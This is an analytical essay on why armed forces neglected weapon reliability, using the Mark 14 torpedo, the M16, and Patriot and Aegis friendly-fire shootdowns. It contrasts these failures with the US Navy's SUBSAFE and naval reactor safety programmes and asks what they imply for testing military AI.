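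Poor preparation made the jams worse. The eight-hour course that the Army introduced in 1966 for troops leaving for Vietnam did not require them to adjust their sights, and many men missed it. One brigade received its rifles ten days before it left. HistoryNet reports that there were no cleaning instructions until mid-1967. The Department of the Army lists earlier instructions, but it also found that rifles went out without their manuals because of how one command had read a regulation. In October 1966 the Army's headquarters in Vietnam rejected wider training at home because it would have used rifles and ammunition meant for the war, even though the headquarters was already having serious trouble with jams and blamed some of them on lack of training.

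Soldiers wrote to their parents about the jams, and the parents wrote to Congress, as an essay on Bunk recounts. A House subcommittee went to Vietnam in June 1967. At least half of the men it interviewed had experienced serious malfunctions with their rifles, and about half wanted the M14 instead.

### Why the services did not supply it

Reliability would have added fighting power in all three cases, and the services' own crews and soldiers suffered most from its absence. If self-interest is enough to make weapons work, it should have been enough here. It eventually was, but the fixes took 21 months for the torpedo and even longer for the rifle.

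The Navy was saving money when it chose not to fire live torpedoes in peacetime and when it cut the missile studies. Cost is a poor explanation for the wartime delays, because the nets and cliffs used in the tests were cheap. It also doesn't explain the powder test, in which engineers were already firing the rifle and only had to record how fast it fired.

Secrecy probably mattered less. Cox describes the magnetic exploder as highly secret, and secrecy may have kept outsiders from questioning it, but he blames the missing tests on money and production. The Japanese navy was extremely secretive about its best torpedo, the Type 93, and still tested it thoroughly.

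Letting an organisation judge its own product did more harm. The Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for the Mark 14 and also decided whether complaints about it were justified. The manager of the M16 programme could order a test and receive the results without his superiors knowing. Until the new buffer arrived, Colt's factory tests used the older type of powder, while troops were firing the new powder. But outside judges may be biased too. The Army compared an early M16 with its own M14 in 1962 and 1963, and its inspector general found that some infantry staff had analysed the results in a way that favoured the M14. Self-evaluation explains the Sparrow's failures least well, since private companies made it and delivered roughly what the Navy had specified and paid for.

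Weak feedback seems the best explanation for the delays. Feedback was weak partly because the people who blamed the users were often partly right. Some submarine captains were too timid, some pilots fired out of range, and some soldiers neglected their rifles, so an office that wanted to believe in its weapon could find a careless user to blame. The Navy removed several captains from command for poor results before it admitted that the torpedoes ran deep.

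Some captains also distorted the record by secretly disconnecting the magnetic exploder at sea, then exaggerating the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. In 1967 the Army sent 12 rifles with chrome-plated chambers to Vietnam for a trial, but a technical team later found two of them and learned that nobody had collected any useful data.

Better information alone would not have been enough, though. Ault noted that earlier reviews of the missiles had made many of the same recommendations, but the results had stayed poor. Someone with authority over the responsible office had to insist on changes. For the torpedo that was King, and for the rifle it was largely Congress.

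### Was rivalry to blame?

Haste did more damage to the M16 than to the other weapons. The Department of the Army concluded that demand for firepower in 1965 left too little time to test the rifle thoroughly, and the war also diverted rifles and ammunition from training. But the Army approved the powder for the rifle's ammunition in 1964, before the rush, when it still regarded the M16 as a special-purpose weapon.

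Rivalry had little to do with the Mark 14's faults, which the Navy failed to find in almost two decades of peace. Japan was preparing for the same war, but it worked on its Type 93 torpedo from the early 1920s until 1935 and tested it on real target ships. Its leaders knew that the American fleet would outnumber theirs, so they put enormous resources into night torpedo attacks. The Type 93 could travel 22 nautical miles, and it sank seven American cruisers, nine destroyers and an abandoned aircraft carrier, killing more than 3,100 sailors.

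In the race models, a state that is behind gambles on a crude weapon. Japan was behind but tested more than the United States, probably because it had years before the war and needed every torpedo to be effective. The American Bureau of Ordnance felt no such pressure. In 1940 it dismissed an accurate naval intelligence report on the Type 93 because it believed Japan could not have built a better torpedo than the American one.

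Japan's Type 93 torpedo was reliable but unsafe for the ships that carried it. It ran on compressed oxygen, which the British and American navies had given up as too dangerous. Japan tested hard for failures that would lose battles, but accepted the risk to its own crews in return for range. At the Battle of Midway, the cruiser *Mogami* threw its torpedoes overboard and survived a severe bombing. The cruiser *Mikuma* kept its torpedoes, which exploded and fatally damaged the ship.

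### What famous failures leave out

These three weapons are well known because they failed badly and somebody investigated. All three are American, and countries without legislative hearings or public archives may have had worse failures that nobody can study. The cases show that an armed force can neglect reliability for years even when doing so harms it, but not how often this happens.

Rushed weapons that worked attract less attention than those that failed. Two rushed changes to the M16 seem to have helped. The Army approved the chrome-plated chamber six weeks after Colt proposed it, without running its own test, relying partly on an Air Force trial of six rifles. It also put the new buffer into production nine months before it began testing it thoroughly. Waiting for another round of trials would have left soldiers with the old parts for longer.

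It is also unclear whether the Army was wrong to send the M16 to Vietnam when it did. By early 1968 most soldiers preferred to carry it, despite their doubts about its reliability. The Army's panel counted stoppages, but it did not estimate how many men died because of them, or how many survived because they had a lighter rifle that fired faster. Without both estimates, the case against fielding the rifle early is weaker than the case against skipping steps that would hardly have delayed it: measuring the rate of fire, plating the chamber, and packing a manual and a cleaning rod with each rifle.

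## Accident investigations: air defences that fired on friendly or civilian aircraft

Submarine captains and the Bureau of Ordnance could argue for months about who was to blame for a missed torpedo. There is less room for argument when an air-defence crew shoots down one of its own side's aircraft, because investigators have wreckage, recordings and witnesses, and commanders usually know within hours that something went wrong. If armed forces quickly repair the faults they can see, they should have quickly repaired the faults that led to these shootdowns.

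### How an air defence decides to fire

The American Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. Aegis does a similar job on US Navy warships. In both, a radar detects an object and a computer keeps a running record, called a track, of its position, speed, height and course. The computer compares the track with the way known threats fly. It also sends a coded signal, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A correct answer marks the aircraft as friendly, but a missing answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because its equipment may be broken or the battery may lack the right codes.

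*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who has studied air-defence crews for more than 35 years. Crews have very little time in either mode. One Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute, and the crew of the warship *Vincennes* had about four minutes.

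### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot units for the invasion of Iraq. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the aircraft's descent matched the flight profile that Patriot's computer used for anti-radiation missiles. That profile was very broad because it covered missiles available anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq might have.

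The battery sent an encrypted IFF signal and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, and the cockpit instruments may not have shown the fault. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could check with battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

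The Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired on the Tornado, killing both men aboard. The British board of inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) says the pilot destroyed the battery, but Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* mentions only that the radar was bombed. There were no casualties.

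By then commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries under him would then fire automatically. The first available launcher fired a missile, which searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

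The officer had a working way to stop the weapon, but he was unclear about which mode it was in and therefore about what his order would do.

The crews also faced far more friendly aircraft than threats. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine threatening ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. American Patriot units mistakenly fired on friendly aircraft twice, or once per 20,500 flights. They fired at only 11 targets in the whole campaign, however, so almost one target in five was friendly. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny error rate per flight can mean that a large share of shots are fired at friendly aircraft.

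### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was in the Strait of Hormuz investigating reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships, and was soon fighting Iranian vessels itself. Its crew mistook Iran Air flight 655, a passenger airliner climbing away from Iran, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The Aegis computer's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. The official investigation mainly blamed stress and human error. Ding points to an earlier decision about the display's design. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left it out, so operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times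 and calculate the change in their heads or on paper.

Another possible cause is that Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received data on that descending aircraft. Or the crew may have misread the airliner's falling distance as falling altitude. Investigators have not settled which of these happened.

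In 1988, the crew might well have held its fire if it had trusted the Aegis data showing that the aircraft was climbing, so too much trust in the computer does not explain that accident. Telling crews to be more sceptical of their machines would have helped in 2003, but it could have made things worse in 1988.

### Who or what was to blame

Hawley mostly blames the 2003 accidents on how the Army used automation and prepared people to supervise it. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he calls the design problem "undisciplined automation". Engineers automate every function they can, then leave operators to watch the computer and overrule it when it is wrong, without checking whether people can do that job. An Army general described the work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People mostly can't do it, because they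 have little to do for long periods, lose track of the situation, and then have to understand it within seconds.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built in the early 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. The Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode, then cut training and used less experienced crews. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, and an officer who investigated the 2003 accidents later told him that the paper had predicted everything.

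Ding traces the mistakes to an earlier stage, when the Pentagon buys software. Under a waterfall process, officials write the requirements first, a contractor builds the system, and its users try it out near the end, when it is too late or too expensive to change the basic design. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the problem or taught crews about it. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because poor IFF left them with too little time and information to overrule the computer.

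He also explains that official inquiries rarely reach this conclusion because serving officers run them and tend to avoid criticising senior procurement officials. The Navy's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* names the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. This shows what the Navy focused on but does not establish that RCA was at fault.

Hawley agrees with Ding that the crews' failings began with decisions made years earlier, and Ding relies on him for much of the Patriot history. They differ mainly about what would help prevent such accidents. The Tornado case gives each some support, because the overly broad missile profile was a design decision, while training on false alarms might have led the crew to wait. Both say little about the missing communications equipment or the return route, which planners drew up without considering where the Patriots were.

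Ding's evidence that better software buying prevents accidents is also thin. His one example of success is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that worked closely with users and repaired its flight-planning program within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. That program was used to schedule aircraft, not to make one-minute decisions about whether to shoot at them.

### Trusting the computer or the crew

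*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which have similar technology but have been used differently. Both systems can identify a track automatically, recommend an attack, or carry one out unless someone stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy has several sailors help identify a track even when Aegis could do it alone, and its training manuals warn that parts of the system may fail.

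Kahn and colleagues attribute the 2003 accidents partly to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the mistake. The Navy's approach did not prevent the *Vincennes* disaster. Both approaches can therefore fail, but comparing these accidents cannot show which fails more often, because they were 15 years apart in different wars and nobody has counted how many times each approach prevented an accident.

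The Navy's approach failed again a month after CSET published its paper. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea during a drone and missile attack by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected safely. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

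The Navy's inquiry into the USS Gettysburg shootdown found missteps, rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that its identification friend-or-foe (IFF) equipment had often failed and that the sailors on watch did not know it was down. Investigators still called the captain's decision to fire neither responsible nor prudent. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions training, teamwork and a lack of "forceful backup" (subordinates did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough), but not the faulty equipment.

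Experiments can separate people's trust in a machine from the other events of a battle. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, some got advice from an AI system and others from a human analyst, and they could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a lot.

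This fits Hawley's view that shallow training is dangerous because it gives crews just enough familiarity to trust the system. But the participants were members of the public who faced no real danger, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a trained crew would behave under attack.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. All six crew members ejected safely.

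Two days later, Swarajya's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Mistakenly Shot Down Three US F-15 Jets* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired three missiles at the jets. The Journal cited three people familiar with initial reports. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the pilot was apparently responding to Iranian drones. If the report is right, the missiles came from an aircraft, not from a ground battery such as Patriot, as many readers would assume from the earlier wording.

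The inquiry has not produced a public explanation. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote in late September that the cause of the mistaken identification was still unclear, though experts who studied images thought a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. In October the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed all three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and gave no cause.

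There is therefore no public evidence that automation played a part. If a pilot fired, a ground battery's automatic mode did not cause the losses, although a radar operator or a data link could have given the pilot a wrong identification. The case is much better evidence of how much damage friendly fire can do. The Congressional Research Service counts four F-15Es destroyed in the campaign, and friendly fire destroyed three of them.

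### The military cost, and the repairs

In 2003 the direct losses were small for a force that size: two aircraft and three lives, plus the damage from the F-16's attack. The indirect harm was probably greater. Ding reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They then needed specific permission for each shot, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. In Hawley's words, the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction could have done.

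This is strong evidence that making a system safer can also make it more useful. Patriot's owners could not use it fully because they could not trust it near their own aircraft. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

Repairs followed, some of them quickly. Putting launchers on standby took less than two weeks, although it created the conditions for the second fatal accident. The Army later replaced this with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It also added more checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer's classification. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, called for IFF checks after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the recommendations. After the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the Navy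 spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. It had found that the IFF problem affected ships well beyond the *Gettysburg*.

The slower, more tedious repairs went less well. As of 2017, Hawley wrote, the Army had not made Patriot training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. Mistakes like those of 2003 kept happening in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. In 2005, the Defense Science Board was puzzled that IFF kept performing badly in exercises and nobody had fixed it. Nearly two decades later, faulty IFF contributed to the *Gettysburg* shootdown. The equipment was different, but the Navy had again gone into combat with identification systems that its crews could not rely on.

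Visible failures thus led to faster action than the torpedo's failures did. An armed force can add a software setting and announce it. But keeping skilled people in the same job for years disrupts careers and unit rotations, and the benefit is hard to see because it consists of accidents that don't happen.

### What switching automation off would cost

Armed forces automate air defence because responding too slowly also kills people. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery had failed to intercept it because of a software timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a fix, but the Army had not treated it as urgent. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board rated eight of the engagements as successes and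 the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Crews who had to approve every step might have responded more slowly and saved fewer people.

A rough calculation shows why a careful commander might accept some fratricide. Suppose that interceptors always work, that a missile that gets through kills 28 people, as at Dhahran, and that shooting down a friendly jet kills two. If p is the chance that a track really is a missile, firing saves 28p lives on average and takes 2(1 − p). It saves more than it takes whenever p is above 2/30, or about 7%. At 10%, nine out of ten shots would hit friendly aircraft, but firing would still save more lives than it took.

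No air force would long tolerate air defences that kept firing on its own aircraft. Pilots would refuse to fly near them or, like the F-16 pilot, would shoot first. An anti-radiation missile mainly endangers one radar and its crew, so firing at one requires much more certainty than firing at a ballistic missile aimed at a barracks. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado thought it was an anti-radiation missile, so they had a much weaker case for acting quickly than if they had thought it was a ballistic missile.

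Hawley supports near-autonomous operation against large salvos of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm people, but opposes it when many friendly aircraft are flying. How much automation makes sense therefore depends on the target, but he describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew could step in.

Working identification friend or foe (IFF) systems and shared radar pictures let a crew fire sooner at enemies and less often at friendly aircraft. Requiring consent before each shot can also prevent mistaken shots, but it takes seconds that the crew may not have.

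Wars that mix missiles with aircraft make the trade-off harder. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but it also expected future Patriot crews to face missiles and aircraft at the same time. Kuwait was under that kind of attack when the three F-15Es went down. On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an American F-16 ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a preliminary finding that the pilot ejected after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The incident also followed a series of drone and missile threats.

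## Safety programmes that lasted: nuclear submarines and nuclear weapons

Air-defence crews kept making similar mistakes for years after investigators had explained the Patriot accidents. The US Navy's submarine force learned much more from its worst accident, the loss of a nuclear submarine to flooding in 1963. It hasn't lost another submarine to flooding since, and the rules it wrote after the accident are still in force. They are probably the best historical evidence that strict safety rules can make an armed force stronger.

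### The loss of the *Thresher*

The *Thresher* was the first of a new class of fast, quiet, deep-diving nuclear submarines. On 10 April 1963 it sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard.

Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the Navy thinks happened. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. The spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air pipes froze and blocked them.

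The *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. About 14% were substandard. If the other joints were similar, more than 400 were weak. The shipyard still stopped testing to keep to the schedule, and the submarine went back to sea.

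### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, 54 days after the accident. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents it as a rare example of safety done well. She thinks its narrow scope is one reason it has been practical. SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep the sea out and those that get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other offices deal with fires, weapons and the reactor.

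For each critical part, the Navy requires a measurement, test result or other record that someone else can verify. Even a perfect weld does not count without records. The Navy also does not accept estimated probabilities of failure, because it usually cannot verify them. This makes SUBSAFE a good deal different from the numerical nuclear limits that Khlaaf and Myers West praise. When workers open a certified system for repairs, they must document and test their work before the system is certified again.

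Under SUBSAFE, three offices share control. The programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule, but can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. A third office audits both. Any of the three can halt certification until the Navy resolves its objection. The Bureau of Ordnance, by contrast, had judged its own torpedo. NASA (2002), the American space agency, compared its methods with the Navy's and summed up the SUBSAFE rule as "no certification, no submarine". It found that the programme was fairly well protected from budget pressure.

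Most members of an audit team come from other shipyards and offices in the programme, so they know the work and can take ideas back to their own sites. In one type of audit, they choose a single component, such as a valve, and find out who installed it, who inspected it, whether those people were qualified, and where the metal came from.

Sullivan said that reviews in the mid-1980s found discipline slipping, as people grew complacent and started to treat requirements as goals. Until 1986 the Navy audited individual submarines but not the shipyards or its own headquarters. It then began auditing every level, including senior management, every two years. The Navy caught the decline without losing a submarine, although the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster in January 1986 added to the urgency.

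### Counting the losses

Sullivan counts 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Leveson's text gives 15. Since 1963 the Navy has lost one submarine, the *Scorpion*, which did not have a SUBSAFE certificate.

The usual comparison overstates the programme's success, because all but three of the earlier losses happened before the end of the Second World War, in much more primitive boats. The three later losses were the *Cochino* in 1949, the *Stickleback* in 1958 and the *Thresher*, or about one every six years. At that rate the Navy would have lost about eight more submarines in the next half-century, so losing only one is still a remarkable improvement. But the *Cochino* sank after battery explosions and the *Stickleback* after a collision. Only the *Thresher* sank in the way that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent, and one such accident is too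 few to estimate how often they would have happened without the programme.

The *Scorpion* was due for a major overhaul in 1967. The Navy wanted its submarines back at sea quickly because of the Cold War, so its senior admiral approved a shorter overhaul and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections. SUBSAFE's quality rules had contributed to delays by making parts such as seawater piping scarce. The *Scorpion* returned to sea without the new emergency system for blowing its ballast tanks, and in May 1968 it sank with 99 men aboard.

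Leveson thinks the most likely cause was one of the submarine's own torpedoes exploding inside it, and Sullivan said that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. If they are right, the loss of the *Scorpion* is not evidence that the programme failed or that skipping its inspections sinks submarines. But the Navy did set aside its new rules within four years of writing them because it was in a hurry.

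An accident in January 2005 is better evidence that the rules work. The *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain head-on. One sailor died and the bow was badly damaged, but the pressure hull held, the emergency blow system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

### Rickover's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. By 2003 its reactors had operated for a combined 5,400 years without a reactor accident, according to the second part of NASA's comparison (2003). From this record, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one accident per 1,800 reactor-years. The Navy had 103 reactors, so an accident about every 17 years would still be consistent with this record.

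Rickover's system depends heavily on choosing and keeping good people. The director interviews every officer who applies to operate a reactor and makes the final decision. Operators train for more than a year before they qualify, and crews stay with their reactor for two or three years at a time. The director serves for eight years, the longest fixed term in the American military, so a director who approves a shortcut may well have to deal with its consequences.

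To avoid depending on quick reactions, the engineers also design reactors that tend to steady themselves and have large safety margins. Operators have enough time to notice a problem and help each other correct it, far more than Patriot crews had.

Operators report very small problems, such as blown fuses and loose wires, so that the programme can fix them before they combine into something worse. By 1991, operators of nine land-based reactors used for development and training had filed about 12,000 reports. Congressional auditors read more than 1,700 of these and found that most of the events were insignificant and that staff had reviewed them thoroughly.

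Naval Reactors combines safety with management, whereas SUBSAFE separates them. It is responsible for designing, building, operating and maintaining the reactors, and for their safety. Its safety section has no special veto, and the director settles disputes. Both arrangements have worked, so an independent safety office can't fully explain the submarine force's record. Someone senior must be willing to delay a ship, and both programmes have usually had such a person.

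### The Soviet submarine fleet

The Soviet Union was behind in nuclear submarines and took more risks, as some of the race models would predict. It rushed its first nuclear missile submarine, *K-19*, into service. In July 1961 a leak cut off cooling to one of the boat's reactors, which had no backup cooling system. Sailors went into the reactor compartment to build one from spare pipes, and eight men died of radiation sickness within weeks. In August 1985 another submarine's reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok, killing ten people. The Soviet Union lost at least three nuclear submarines at sea between 1970 and 1989, while the United States lost none.

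Some of the risks the Soviets took improved performance. The Alfa class had compact reactors cooled by liquid metal and could exceed 40 knots, faster than American submarines of the time. But if the metal got too cold, it solidified and could ruin the reactor. The US Navy gave up some speed by being more cautious. Rickover had tried a liquid-metal reactor in the *Seawolf* in the 1950s, but he replaced it with a water-cooled one after trouble with leaks.

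The two fleets also differed in shipyard quality, crew training and the number of boats built. The Soviet government kept most of its accidents secret at the time. A programme like SUBSAFE would probably have saved some Soviet submarines, but nobody can say how many.

### What the Navy gained

In the 1980s Western analysts generally thought that more than half of American missile submarines were on patrol at any time, and well under a third of Soviet ones. Safety may explain only a little of that difference, even though a navy with safer submarines might be expected to keep more of them at sea. Each American missile submarine had two crews who took turns, and the Soviet navy chose to keep many of its boats ready in or near port.

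The US Navy's experience is more direct evidence. After the *Thresher* sank, the Navy limited how deep all its submarines could dive until it understood the accident, so one boat's failure made the whole fleet less useful. Inspections later allowed the Navy to operate submarines for longer. In 1969 it developed periodic checks so that the *Queenfish* could stay in service for an extra year before its next overhaul. The Navy now lets submarines keep diving to their full test depth on the basis of those checks.

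Reactor safety mattered even more, because an accident could have turned the public against the nuclear fleet. Nuclear ships made up 40% of the Navy's combatants, according to the White House's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a budget review that gave Naval Reactors its highest rating. The programme measures its success partly by how far its ships travel safely, so it has a reason to keep them at sea as well as safe. The DNFSB, an independent board that oversees safety at American defence nuclear sites, praised the programme's commitment to protecting the public (DNFSB 2003). The programme still publishes yearly safety reports, including the *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit 2026).

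This record helped the US Navy gain access to some foreign ports, but not all. Japan agreed to host a nuclear-powered American aircraft carrier from 2008, which would have been unlikely after a serious accident. New Zealand banned nuclear-powered ships by law in 1987, even though the US Navy had never had a reactor accident.

On the whole, safety made American submarines more useful. The Navy accepted lower speed, longer overhauls and scarce parts, and got boats that it could send deep and far away with some confidence. It has never had to decide whether to keep accepting these drawbacks during a long war at sea.

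### Always and never

When the Navy has doubts about a submarine, it can keep the boat in port and usually loses little by waiting. Nuclear weapons are harder to make safe because a weapon that does not fire when ordered has also failed. In a passage from *The Limits of Safety* (1993), quoted by Milan in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that he thought American leaders were asking the impossible. They wanted forces that could always strike, at any hour and even after a devastating attack, but would never have a serious accident or launch without permission.

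Carter (1985), a physicist who later became US defence secretary, noted that commanders needed procedures to reconcile the duty not to shoot until told with the duty to shoot when told. The United States adopted one such procedure in the 1960s, when it began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with locks so that nobody could use them without a code from higher command. The Navy kept these locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, because an attack might destroy the headquarters that held the codes and leave a submarine with locked missiles unable to retaliate.

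The Air Force installed locks on its Minuteman missiles, but Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later said that it had set the codes to eight zeros so that they would not slow down a launch. The Air Force disputes this. Sagan found a clearer case from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when an unauthorised launch would have been most dangerous. To be ready sooner, officers at an Air Force base in Montana rigged their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without the usual outside controls.

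Safer warheads also met resistance, because they reduced performance. By the 1980s engineers had an explosive that was much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash, but it was heavier for the same power. The Navy, which would not let a submarine sail with an undocumented weld, still chose the older explosive for the W88 warhead on its submarine-launched Trident missiles, because the safer one would have meant shorter range or fewer warheads per missile.

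Sagan thought the near misses he studied reflected limits on how safe any organisation can be, not incompetence, and that the armed forces had done better than anyone should have expected. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* is more optimistic, arguing that engineers can prevent whole classes of accidents without predicting each one, for example by using less dangerous materials or making a system simpler. SUBSAFE supports this view for flooding. The view is harder to apply to a missile on alert, because the missile's readiness to launch is both the main danger and the reason for having it.

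An autonomous weapon poses the same problem on a smaller scale. A rule that makes it hold fire when target identification is uncertain will protect some clinics but also let some tanks escape.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2003) asks which features of an industry make one approach to safety more suitable than another. American submarines had several features that most military AI lacks.

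According to NASA's first report, the submarines' designers and senior managers routinely go to sea on the trials after construction or major repairs. This is more unusual than the danger to the crew, which the crews of the *Thresher* and of Soviet submarines also faced. Of the 129 people who died on the *Thresher*, 17 were civilians. A programmer who updates target-recognition software is seldom near the drone that uses it. An army could insist that the company's engineers attend live trials, but many of the people endangered by the software will be civilians in another country.

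The Navy is also the only buyer of American nuclear submarines. Naval Reactors sets the technical requirements and relies on 30 to 35 critical suppliers, many of which do much of their business with the nuclear fleet. Its two design laboratories work only for the fleet. An army can have similar control over a company that makes guidance software only for its missiles, but it has much less over a company that sells a general AI model to millions of civilian customers and can change it without asking the army.

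The pace of change is a bigger obstacle. Naval Reactors developed 27 reactor designs in the 55 years to 2003, so it could use what it learned from one in the next. A new submarine takes about five years to build, which leaves time to collect evidence on each part. Even experienced organisations find unfamiliar work harder. A speaker from the Navy's submarine missile programme said in a talk published by the Naval Submarine League that the programme did well "with the familiar" but found new projects more challenging.

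Leveson describes how paperwork can fail to protect software. In April 1999 a rocket left an $800 million American military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered −0.1992476 in a file instead of −1.992476. A colleague compared the printout with the correct list, missed the error and signed the form. Quality inspectors checked only that the form had all its signatures, because this type of data had never caused trouble and they had rated it as low risk. The project also had independent reviewers, as SUBSAFE does, but they tested the program with other numbers, and nobody tested the file used in flight.

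An army could easily repeat this mistake by testing one version of an AI model and fielding the next. If the model changes every month and testing takes six weeks, the approved version will always be out of date. The army could freeze the software, but then it would miss improvements, including defences against the enemy's latest jamming. SUBSAFE's rule for repairs suggests testing again after every change, which is practical for a pipe but much less so for a model whose behaviour may change unexpectedly.

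Even with enough time, the army would need to know what counts as proof that a program is reliable. Engineers can measure a joint and know what pressure it should withstand, but a program that has correctly identified 10,000 vehicles may still misidentify the next one if it is in fog or under a camouflage net.

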